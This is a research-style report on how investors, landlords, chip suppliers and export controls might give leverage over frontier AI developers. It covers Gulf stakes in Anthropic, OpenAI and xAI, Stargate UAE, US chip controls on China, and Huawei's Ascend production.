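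These stakes are worth a lot of money but carry few votes. The Chinese report *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (界面, 2026) says that MGX had a paper gain of about $20 billion at Anthropic's closing price on its first day of trading, making MGX one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors, excluding founders and strategic shareholders. That gain equals only 1.1% of the $1.75 trillion that Anthropic was worth that day. MGX's whole stake is larger because its value also includes what MGX paid. If MGX paid $10 billion, which is only a guess, it owns about 1.7% of Anthropic.

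Humain called itself a "significant" minority shareholder in xAI, but after xAI merged with SpaceX, its share of the combined company was very small. The Circuit's *Gulf funds build future influence in backing Elon Musk's ventures* put the merged company's value at $1.25 trillion, so Humain owned about 0.24% if its shares were still worth the $3 billion it had paid. Mubadala has more reason to expect Elon Musk's attention because it is one of SpaceX's largest investors. None of these investors could outvote Musk or the founders of Anthropic.

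### Could the developers have done without Gulf money?

xAI is the easiest developer to check, because the size of Humain's investment is public. Humain provided 15% of the $20 billion round, and the total Gulf share was higher because MGX also took part. Without Humain, xAI would have been $3 billion short, which is less than three months of capital spending at its 2025 rate. xAI merged with SpaceX shortly afterwards and could then draw on income from satellite internet. It could probably have managed without Humain, though it might have had to build more slowly for a while.

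Anthropic could have refused MGX's money even more easily. On February 10, 2026, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was in talks to put "hundreds of millions of dollars" into a round of more than $20 billion. Two days later, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion. If MGX put in less than $1 billion, it provided at most 3.3% of the round, and other investors could easily have replaced that money.

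MGX may have invested more than that. Anthropic was worth about 4.6 times as much after its first day of trading as in the February round, so $1 billion invested in February could have gained at most $3.6 billion. Most of MGX's $20 billion gain must have come from a larger February investment than Bloomberg expected, or from shares it bought in other rounds. Early purchases are the most likely explanation, because those shares were the cheapest.

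Anthropic would not have depended on Gulf money by late 2026 even if the Gulf had supplied a much larger share of its funding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company had spent very little money, since it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If a seventh of the money raised had come from the Gulf, Anthropic would still have had about $111 billion without it. Anthropic will need much of that cash for its computing commitments, but its listing brought in tens of billions more. Gulf News reported that investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic was offering.

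OpenAI would have found it harder to refuse Gulf money, because its finances were weaker than Anthropic's and MGX was one of the investors leading its $122 billion round. A lead investor also helps persuade others to join, so OpenAI could have lost more than MGX's own contribution.

### Anthropic changes its mind

Anthropic used to turn away Gulf money. In March 2024, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares, worth more than $1 billion. Anthropic, whose founders had the right to reject a buyer, ruled out Saudi buyers over national security concerns, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*, which cites CNBC.

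Anthropic lost very little by that refusal, because FTX was going to use the proceeds to repay its customers, whoever bought the shares.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had also made a broader argument for caution, writing that "Democracies need to be able to set the terms" on which powerful AI enters the world, partly so that nobody could overpower them. Taking money from monarchies gives them a share of the profits and gives the company a reason to listen to them, though it doesn't give them control of the technology.

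In July 2025 Amodei told employees on Slack that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message, and The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* describes it. Amodei accepted that the plan would "enrich dictators" and called this "a real downside". But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

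Amodei based his argument on competition. Some of Anthropic's rivals in the race to build advanced AI already had Gulf backers. MGX had joined OpenAI's Stargate venture that January, and QIA had invested in xAI the month before. Any money Anthropic refused could go to a competitor that, in Anthropic's view, cared less about safety.

US policy had also changed. In May 2025 President Trump visited Abu Dhabi, and American companies announced plans for a large AI campus there. National security objections to UAE money became harder for an American company to defend when its own government was arranging to send the UAE advanced chips, though the moral objection was as strong as before.

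Anthropic found a Gulf investor within two months. In September 2025 it named QIA as a "significant" investor in its $13 billion round, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source the company had previously ignored. QIA invested again in February 2026, citing its "long-term commitment" to Anthropic (QIA, 2026). Anthropic may have kept refusing Saudi money, since Semafor's June 2026 list of Gulf holdings shows a Saudi stake only in xAI.

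Critics thought the change undermined Anthropic's image as the ethical developer. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasted the memo with the company's long effort to present itself as safety-first. Kurko's *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (2025) described an "ethical reversal" but acknowledged that the dilemma might be unavoidable.

The critics are right that Anthropic gave up a principle, and the downside Amodei described has turned out to be large. Abu Dhabi has made about $20 billion on paper from Anthropic's success. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic had to accept that downside. Its 2026 fundraising suggests that it could have turned down MGX that year without much difficulty. But in July 2025 it was a much smaller company and could not know that investors would soon offer more than it asked for.

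Anthropic's reversal suggests that a safety-minded developer will take Gulf money when its rivals do, even if this hurts its reputation. It is only weak evidence that such a developer cannot survive without the money. A developer that refuses alone gives up funding that its rivals still receive. If OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all agreed to refuse, none of them would have fallen behind the others, but Anthropic's rivals had already accepted by the time it reconsidered.

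### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a planned 1 GW data center in Abu Dhabi and the first part of a campus that could reach 5 GW. Khazna, which G42 owns, is building it (The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025)). According to Converge Digest, OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it jointly, using Nvidia's GB300 systems and Cisco's networking equipment, and SoftBank is also backing it. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) puts the cost of the 1 GW data center at $30 billion.

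Very little of the planned capacity is ready. In December 2025, the first 200 megawatts were due in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). On December 8, 2026, Khazna announced that it had finished the two buildings that will house this capacity (Nagraj, 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*). The buildings were only then entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and other equipment before customers can use it (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). In October 2025, G42 had expected to complete the full gigawatt within three years, by late 2028.

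Oracle had handed over about 900 megawatts at Abilene by September 2026, whereas OpenAI may not get even the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi all to itself. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the completed cluster could connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models. According to the promotional website UAE Preferred, however, the site is for American companies. Much of the planned work is answering users' requests quickly, so a shutdown would probably disrupt service to customers in the region more than the training of OpenAI's next model.

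G42 will be OpenAI's landlord in Abu Dhabi, much as SB Energy will be in Ohio. But Sheikh Tahnoon, a senior official, both controls G42 and chairs MGX, one of OpenAI's main investors. If he and OpenAI fell out, OpenAI could lose the data center and a source of new money at the same time. OpenAI could withstand that for now because the site is small and not yet working, but the threat would be more serious if the campus ever reached 5 GW.

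### What Washington gets from export licenses

G42 can't simply order Nvidia's best chips because of export controls, which are government rules on which goods companies may sell to which countries. Hancock reported that the campus received its first shipment in May 2026, a year after the project's announcement.

The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States in return for access to the chips and other American technology, according to Reuters. Heim and colleagues had discussed a similar bargain, in which a country would get chips in exchange for accepting AI oversight. The UAE deal is evidence that a government will change its policy to get chips. The US government used the deal to weaken China's position and bring in investment. It could also have asked for AI safety measures, such as outside testing of any model trained on the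 campus.

Washington's threat to withhold chips is more believable than most of the private threats in the earlier cases, because the government would lose no sales by refusing. The UAE would also struggle to replace the chips, because it has promised to give up Chinese hardware, the obvious alternative.

The US government can use this leverage repeatedly as the campus grows, because it can refuse to approve the next shipment of chips even though it can't easily recover those already in Abu Dhabi. Abilene needs about 400,000 chips for 1.2 GW. At the same ratio, Stargate UAE would need about 67,000 for its first 200 MW, another 267,000 to reach 1 GW, and about 1.7 million in total for the full 5 GW campus.

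That also gives OpenAI some protection from its landlord, G42, which would risk losing the chips for the rest of the campus if it locked out OpenAI and Oracle.

Export licensing gives Washington little leverage over OpenAI itself, which needs no export license to use chips in Texas or Ohio. If Washington blocked the Abu Dhabi site to make OpenAI test a model more carefully, OpenAI would lose 200 megawatts that it isn't using yet. The government's leverage would grow only if American developers moved much more of their computing abroad.

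The US government also has its own reasons not to refuse shipments. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the Gulf's money and speed give the United States "an external accelerator" for building AI infrastructure. A government that shares this view will not want to delay shipments over safety, particularly if a delay might also stop the UAE from investing in American data centers.

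### The war with Iran

In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, which fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Reuters found that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

Iran also threatened Stargate UAE directly. In April its armed forces released a video with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight" and a map that purported to show the site. Two people confirmed the location to Reuters. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran has targeted during the war.

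Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus. It would probably spread most of the 5 GW of capacity across the country instead of putting it all on one site of about ten square miles. Officials were considering underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for military and other sensitive data. The new designs include interceptors and jamming equipment against drones and missiles. The first phase was to continue at its original site with some extra protection. G42 said that work was progressing as planned.

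The first phase missed its third-quarter target. The war may have caused the delay, but large data centers are often late, and neither G42 nor its partners have blamed the war.

Renting from several suppliers doesn't protect a developer much if their data centers are all within range of the same missiles. Spreading the UAE's capacity over more sites would make it harder to destroy, but probably less useful for the largest training runs, which work best with many chips close together. Every site would still depend on the UAE's government and on American chips.

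The war doesn't seem to have reduced Gulf investment in AI companies. MGX and QIA both joined Anthropic's $65 billion round in May, two months after the attacks. In June, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reported that MGX had relied on outside investors for the first time. It ultimately raised $49 billion, $4 billion more than its target. Daniel Benaim, a former US State Department official, told Reuters that the war had been an "economic earthquake" for countries that had long marketed themselves as safe havens. If so, a Gulf fund may see owning shares in a company that trains its models in Texas as safer than building a data center beside an air base.

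### Do Gulf investors want a say?

Gulf funds may simply want a good return. MGX owns shares in three competing developers, as an investor would if it expected AI to be profitable but didn't know who would win. Varghese reports that when MGX's directors reviewed their holdings in October, they noted strong revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI. MGX also said it was excited to support Anthropic's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research" (The National (2026)). In the same sentence, it mentioned more computing capacity and new products. MGX was praising what Anthropic was already doing, and its statement did not make the money conditional on any of these things.

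The Circuit, by contrast, describes the investments in Musk's companies as a way to build future influence. There is good evidence that the UAE's money has influenced the US government's decisions about chips, since investment in American data centers was one of the conditions for access to the chips. The evidence that its money influenced OpenAI is weaker. OpenAI and MGX became partners in Stargate in January 2025, and OpenAI announced the Abu Dhabi campus four months later. MGX's backing may have helped Abu Dhabi win the project. OpenAI also had an ordinary business reason to accept, because G42 offered to build a data center when OpenAI couldn't borrow cheaply enough to build its own.

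MGX could also influence disputes between companies it invests in. It has shares in both Anthropic and SpaceX, which rents computing power to Anthropic, and its directors noted that SpaceX's revenue from these rentals was growing faster. If SpaceX carried out Musk's threat to take back the machines over safety, MGX could lose money on both investments. It would probably urge the companies to settle, and it has no financial reason to care whether the settlement makes Claude safer.

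Gulf funds can replace investors who set conditions, which is the biggest concern for anyone hoping to use investment to make AI safer. Suppose that investors offering $5 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion round in May had insisted on outside safety testing, and Anthropic had refused. MGX could have supplied the $5 billion with about a tenth of its first fund, if it had that much left after investing in 14 companies. The cautious investors would have given up their shares without reducing the amount Anthropic raised.

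But Anthropic had plenty of other investors. Its February round grew to $30 billion, and its listing drew far more orders than it could fill. Without Gulf money, it could still have turned down a small group of investors who asked for safety testing. Gulf funds make the problem worse mainly when other money is scarce, which is also when such a condition would otherwise be most effective.

Sovereign funds outside the Gulf could ask for conditions too. Singapore's GIC led Anthropic's February round with the investment firm Coatue. Lead investors usually negotiate the terms of a private round, so GIC was better placed than MGX or QIA to ask for outside testing. GIC (2026) attributed the investment to Anthropic's success in selling AI to businesses, and called itself "an investor of choice for category-creating technology companies". A fund that competes for founders' approval has a reason not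 to ask for a delay.

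## Chinese developers and Huawei chips

The US government licenses Nvidia's best chips for sale to Abu Dhabi but not to China. It has restricted sales to China since October 2022. This is the only case in which anyone has used a chokepoint against AI developers for years rather than just threatening to.

DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have kept releasing strong models anyway. They seem to have trained most of them on Nvidia chips they bought before the rules tightened, rented abroad or got in other ways. They are now moving some of their work to Huawei's Ascend accelerators.

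### Four years of export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the US export rules. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says the rules are meant to limit China's access to technology that could modernize its military.

| Date | What changed for China |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
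| October 2023 | Tighter limits, which caught the slower chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider some sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X |
| November 2026 | Controls on data centers abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies |

BIS's January 2026 *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* reopened part of the market. According to Forkast, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its "total processing performance" is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H200, at about 15,800, qualifies, but the newer B300, at about 54,000, does not.

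The conditions published in the Federal Register cap a seller's shipments of a product to China at half of what it ships to American customers. The Chinese buyer must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

Few sales followed. H200 shipments stalled while companies waited for approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. Forkast thinks the conditions made the business unworkable for Nvidia. The Chinese government had also begun to discourage purchases. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia made specially for them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* describes official pressure to meet up to 80% of demand with domestic chips.

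TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that before the November 2026 rule, a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an Nvidia chip could still rent time on one outside China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that a seller now needs a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100s, far too few to train a frontier model.

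Data centers that already had Chinese customers must get a license by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Because these data centers will need more American chips, BIS is using the threat of restrictions to press them to drop those customers. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS also requires licenses for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on.

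None of these rules lets a Chinese developer earn access to Nvidia's best chips by, for example, letting outsiders test its models. The controls can therefore show how well withholding chips works and how fast those denied them find replacements, but not whether a developer would change its safety practices to avoid being cut off.

### Stockpiles, smuggling and rented machines

Chinese companies had time to prepare for some of the controls. In the last months of 2024, before the memory rule took effect, they bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's Ascend 910C needs eight stacks, so that was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its remaining stockpiled memory in 2026. It also estimates that Huawei got around the controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo.

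Smuggling has probably brought more computing power into China than Huawei now makes in a year. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). xAI's first 100,000 chips in Memphis, which were H100s, drew about 130 MW, and at that ratio 1.5 GW would power about 1.15 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's entire 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s. However, the smuggled chips arrived over several years, and nobody can count them precisely.

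Since 2024, US investigators have been looking into whether Nvidia chips reached China through Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that bought large numbers of them, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China.

Renting was easier and, for many customers, legal. Since November 2023, BIS had required a license to ship advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. But a Chinese company could rent machines that someone else owned. The November rule seems to have hurt this rental business quickly. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis had by December 5 counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.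 It thinks Chinese developers may respond by training at home and serving customers from abroad.

Chinese developers have also learned to train models with less computing power. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report, from December 2024, puts the final training run at 2.8 million chip-hours, not counting earlier experiments. The run took about eight weeks on 2,048 H800s, the slower version of the H100 that Nvidia sold in China until the 2023 rule. Meta had used about 31 million chip-hours on H100s to train the largest Llama 3.1 model that year. Efficiency helps a developer that is short of chips to keep going, but it doesn't give it a lasting advantage over American developers with more chips, because DeepSeek publishes its methods and they can copy them.

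### Huawei's chips and SuperPoDs

Huawei's newest accelerator, the Ascend 950, performs a quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, about half as many as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Unlike the H100, it can also use 4-bit numbers, and with them it is about as fast as the H100 is with 8-bit numbers. That may be why Tom's Hardware places it between the H100 and H200, while Epoch AI counts it as half an H100. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the Ascend 950 at 4-bit operations.

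Huawei's chips are cheaper than Nvidia's, but the lower price no longer makes up for their lower performance. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that an earlier Ascend, the 910B, was a third as powerful as Nvidia's H100 and cost a third as much. The better version of the Ascend 950 probably costs about $20,000, compared with $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, a buyer gets about 3.4 times as much 4-bit computing per dollar from Nvidia.

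Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips, while Nvidia's fastest network connects 72 in one rack. Tom's Hardware reports that CloudMatrix draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system. The next version, which Huawei calls a SuperPoD, was due in late 2026 and connects 8,192 chips. On paper, one SuperPoD has the 4-bit computing power of about 1,200 Nvidia B300 chips, or 17 of the 72-chip racks.

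How much of that computing power a developer can use depends on the job. In an Nvidia rack, every chip can send data to every other chip at full speed, but in a SuperPoD, data between distant chips has to pass through several shared links that may be congested. The software therefore has to keep most of the traffic between neighboring chips. Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how well this works. The SuperPoD's extra power consumption is less of a problem in China than it would be for OpenAI, which is short of electricity.

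### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million much more powerful chips. In H100-equivalents, a unit based on arithmetic speed, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI computing power, so all Chinese companies together would produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, almost 5% of Nvidia's output.

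The table compares this with other estimates, including one from a report that TrendForce summarized.

| Estimate | Year | Huawei chips | Computing power compared with Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce's summary, optimistic case | 2025 | 800,000 | 5% |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Under 4%, and 6% at most |
| TrendForce's summary, optimistic case | 2026 | 2 million | 4% |
| TrendForce's summary, optimistic case | 2027 | 4 million | 2% |
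| Epoch AI, using only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory | 2028 | Not given | About 1% |

Huawei's share falls in these forecasts even as it makes more chips, because Nvidia is increasing its output and improving its chips faster.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated a much higher ceiling of tens of millions of processor dies a year if SMIC, China's leading foundry, used all its advanced capacity for Ascend. But a die is only the silicon that does the arithmetic, and Huawei can't sell it as an accelerator without memory.

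Memory is the tightest limit for now. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and the remaining 750,000 use a slower kind that Chinese companies can make in quantity. Downing (2026) found in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume in November. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei has admitted it can't meet demand, although it has also brought forward its next training chip by nine months.

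As memory supplies improve, the chips themselves become the bigger problem. Export controls keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China, so SMIC fits only about half as many transistors into each square millimeter as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits, but not in an Ascend chip until 2030. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until then.

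Epoch AI estimates that, even under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. By this estimate, China will need well over eight years from the first export controls to replace what it can't buy from Nvidia, compared with the twelve months that the hypothetical developer in the first section needed to replace its largest supplier.

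### Training on Ascend and running on Ascend

Press reports often do not clearly distinguish between training a model on Huawei's chips and running a finished model on them. Running a model is much easier because each request needs relatively few chips and a failure affects only some users. Training requires thousands of chips to work in step for weeks. Feng (2026) reported in June, in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, that Chinese chipmakers were succeeding at running models but struggling with training them.

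Post-training comes in between. A developer first pre-trains a model on an enormous amount of text, then adjusts it in post-training, which uses much less computing.

| Model | What developers have done on Ascend | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R2 | Tried to train it, failed and went back to Nvidia | Epoch AI's account |
| DeepSeek V4 | A separate, Huawei-led team post-trained it | Technical report |
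| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek runs it for customers | Code that DeepSeek released |
| DeepSeek V5 | DeepSeek reportedly plans to train it in 2027 | Press reports |
| Intern Lumina U2 | Its developers trained it and run it entirely on Ascend | Technical report |
| Zhipu's GLM-Image | Zhipu trained it on Ascend | Zhipu's announcement |

Huawei sent engineers to help with R2, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report by the team that post-trained V4, describes adjusting all of the model's parameters. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports that the team used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. This is an advance on R2, but the team started from a model that DeepSeek had already pre-trained.

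DeepSeek has published the software it uses to serve V4.1 Flash to customers on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The reported plan to train V5 on Ascend is much less certain. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes it to a Chinese newspaper that cited unnamed industry sources.

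The two models with the clearest claims to full training on Ascend both work with images. According to the technical report on *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), moving from Nvidia meant rebuilding several kernels that existed only for Nvidia's chips. Zhipu announced in January 2026 that it had trained its image generator, GLM-Image, on Ascend. When it released its large language model GLM-5 the next month, it listed Ascend among the chips that could run the model, which is a weaker claim than some press coverage made.

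No developer of the largest Chinese models has advertised training on domestic chips. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists three models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. A Chinese company would get a lot of publicity for such a claim, so the developers that haven't made it probably used Nvidia chips.

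The same report estimates that training a 2-trillion-parameter model would take about 60,000 Ascend 910Cs, equal to only 4% of the number of chips Huawei is making in 2026. Huawei could supply one such project if it made the project a priority, so software seems to be a harder problem than chip supply for a single training run. The chip shortage matters more for the rest of a developer's work, such as testing ideas for the next model and serving customers.

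The software may improve quickly. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe a trade in which Huawei supplies chips that DeepSeek can't get elsewhere and DeepSeek's engineers make them useful for its models. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027. DeepSeek would then have replaced an American supplier that the Chinese government doesn't control with a Chinese one that also designs Pangu, the closest competitor to DeepSeek's models. It would also compete with every other Chinese developer for Huawei's limited output.

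### How far behind are Chinese models?

At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch AI combined scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, then measured how long Chinese models took to match a given level after an American model reached it.

The method covers only released models, and American companies keep some of their strongest models private. Developers can also tune a model to do well on familiar tests. The estimate is nearly a year old, and most of the models it uses came out before American developers' largest new data centers opened.

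Chinese models are only months behind American ones, even though Chinese chips are three to four years behind. The most likely explanation is that Chinese developers haven't depended on Chinese chips for training. They have had Nvidia's, and they can learn from published research and from using American models. If the November rule stops them from renting chips and their stockpiles run out, the gap between the models may widen toward the gap between the chips.

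### Did the controls speed up China's self-sufficiency?

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He argued that they had given Chinese companies the motive and the government support to develop their own chips faster. Huang had an interest in criticizing the controls because Nvidia was losing billions of dollars in sales, but later events partly support him. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. DeepSeek's engineers probably would not have spent months making Ascend usable if they could have bought all the B300s they wanted.

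The other view is that China would have moved to domestic chips even without US export controls. Huawei released CANN, its alternative to Nvidia's software, in 2018, four years before the first controls. When the US government offered to allow H200 sales in 2026, the Chinese government kept promoting domestic hardware, which suggests the controls weren't its only reason. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay.

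Both views can be right, because the controls increased demand for Huawei's chips but also cut off the memory and machines Huawei needs to make them.

China appears to be losing much more computing power than it is gaining. If Chinese companies had been free to buy even a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output, they would have received about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times what Huawei will make. China may benefit later, because a developer that has moved all its software to Huawei's Ascend chips by 2028 will be less vulnerable if the United States again refuses to sell it chips. Lifting the export controls would not restore that American leverage.

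### Could developers elsewhere turn to China?

If American cloud companies agreed to refuse any developer that skipped a safety test, the developer might try to rent Huawei machines instead, but there aren't nearly enough. OpenAI's site in Abilene is planned to hold about 400,000 Nvidia chips. If each has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, as Nvidia's GB200 does on paper, that site alone will have more computing power than all the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026. Chinese developers already want more of these Huawei chips than they can get.

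The US government also discourages anyone outside China from using Huawei's chips. In May 2025, the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export rules, even outside China. A week later, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Ascends, but her office withdrew the statement within a day. The UAE gave up Chinese hardware as part of its deal for American chips. An American developer that left its cloud provider to train on Huawei's chips would risk breaking US export rules.

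Chinese models are much easier to get than Chinese chips, because many developers let anyone download their weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. Microsoft offered DeepSeek's R1 on Azure nine days after its release in January 2025. That November, AI Singapore, a government-backed program, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

A company that builds products on other developers' models could download a Chinese model if OpenAI and Anthropic both refused to serve it until it met a safety standard. The model would be some months behind theirs, but the Chinese developer couldn't take the weights back. The company could also adapt the model, since the SLAI T-Rex team needed only 1,000 chips of modest power to post-train one of the largest. But it would still have to run the model somewhere, and a cloud provider could refuse to host it.

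A frontier developer gains much less from the same weights. Anthropic couldn't replace Claude with a model seven months behind and expect to keep its customers, and it would still need hundreds of thousands of chips to train a better one. Huawei might have chips to spare for foreign developers by 2030 if its output reaches the top of Epoch AI's range, although Chinese demand will also have grown.

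## The cases compared: is outside leverage shrinking?

Frontier developers have so far replaced the suppliers that were quickest to replace, finding new cloud providers, landlords and investors. Nearly all still depend on one or two companies for chip designs and on TSMC to manufacture the chips. The table shows where they stood in late 2026.

| Developer | Data centers | Accelerators | Manufacturing | Outside money |
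|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Owned | Its own design, mostly with Broadcom | TSMC | Hardly needed |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Owned | Nvidia | TSMC, with Terafab planned | Several sources |
| OpenAI | Several suppliers | Mostly Nvidia, with its own chip to come | TSMC | Several sources, often with a guarantor |
| Anthropic | Several suppliers | Four kinds | Mainly TSMC | Several sources |
| Chinese developers | Owned and rented | Nvidia and Huawei | TSMC for Nvidia's chips, SMIC for Huawei's | Unclear |

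"Several suppliers" can hide a very large one, as SpaceX currently is for Anthropic.

The next table gives rough estimates of how long a developer would need to replace what it lost if it had no substitute on order. The shortest estimate for machines comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which reports that the compute provider CoreWeave took about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

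| What the developer loses | Estimated replacement time | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One investor in a funding round | Weeks | Anthropic's rounds drew more money than it asked for |
| Rented machines, when a rival has chips in hand | Weeks to 3 months | CoreWeave's installation times |
| Rented machines, in a shortage | 12 to 18 months | How far ahead Anthropic buys |
| A very large new site | About 2 years | SB Energy's schedule in Ohio |
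| Nvidia, by designing a chip | About 3.5 years | OpenAI's Jalapeño |
| TSMC | 3 years or more | A guess, since rivals have little spare capacity |
| All the best foreign chips and chipmaking machines | Well over 8 years | Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei will still make far less computing power than Nvidia in 2030, eight years after the first export controls |

The developers in these cases wanted lower prices, faster construction, or more machines than one company could provide. None seems to have left a supplier to escape a safety condition.

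The developers differ most in their access to money. Google could pay for its own chips and buildings, and xAI found investors who trusted Elon Musk. OpenAI wanted to own its data centers but couldn't borrow cheaply enough. Only Chinese developers have had a supplier refuse them, and the US government ordered that refusal.

### How control of a hub becomes power

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponised interdependence* how governments gain power from economic networks that companies built for profit. Businesses tend to join the provider that already has the most connections, because that is cheapest and most useful, and the provider becomes a hub. Any one business would then lose by leaving, since a rival hub is worth little until many others move too.

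A government with legal authority over the hub can collect information about everyone who uses it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut someone off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. When the United States and its allies agreed, they could use SWIFT to watch payments and to exclude a country's banks.

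Besides controlling a hub, a government needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the company running it. The United States could collect huge amounts of data from American internet companies, but it had no institutions that could make them cut other businesses off. In oil, the obstacle is the market itself, where so many sellers compete that there is no single point to control.

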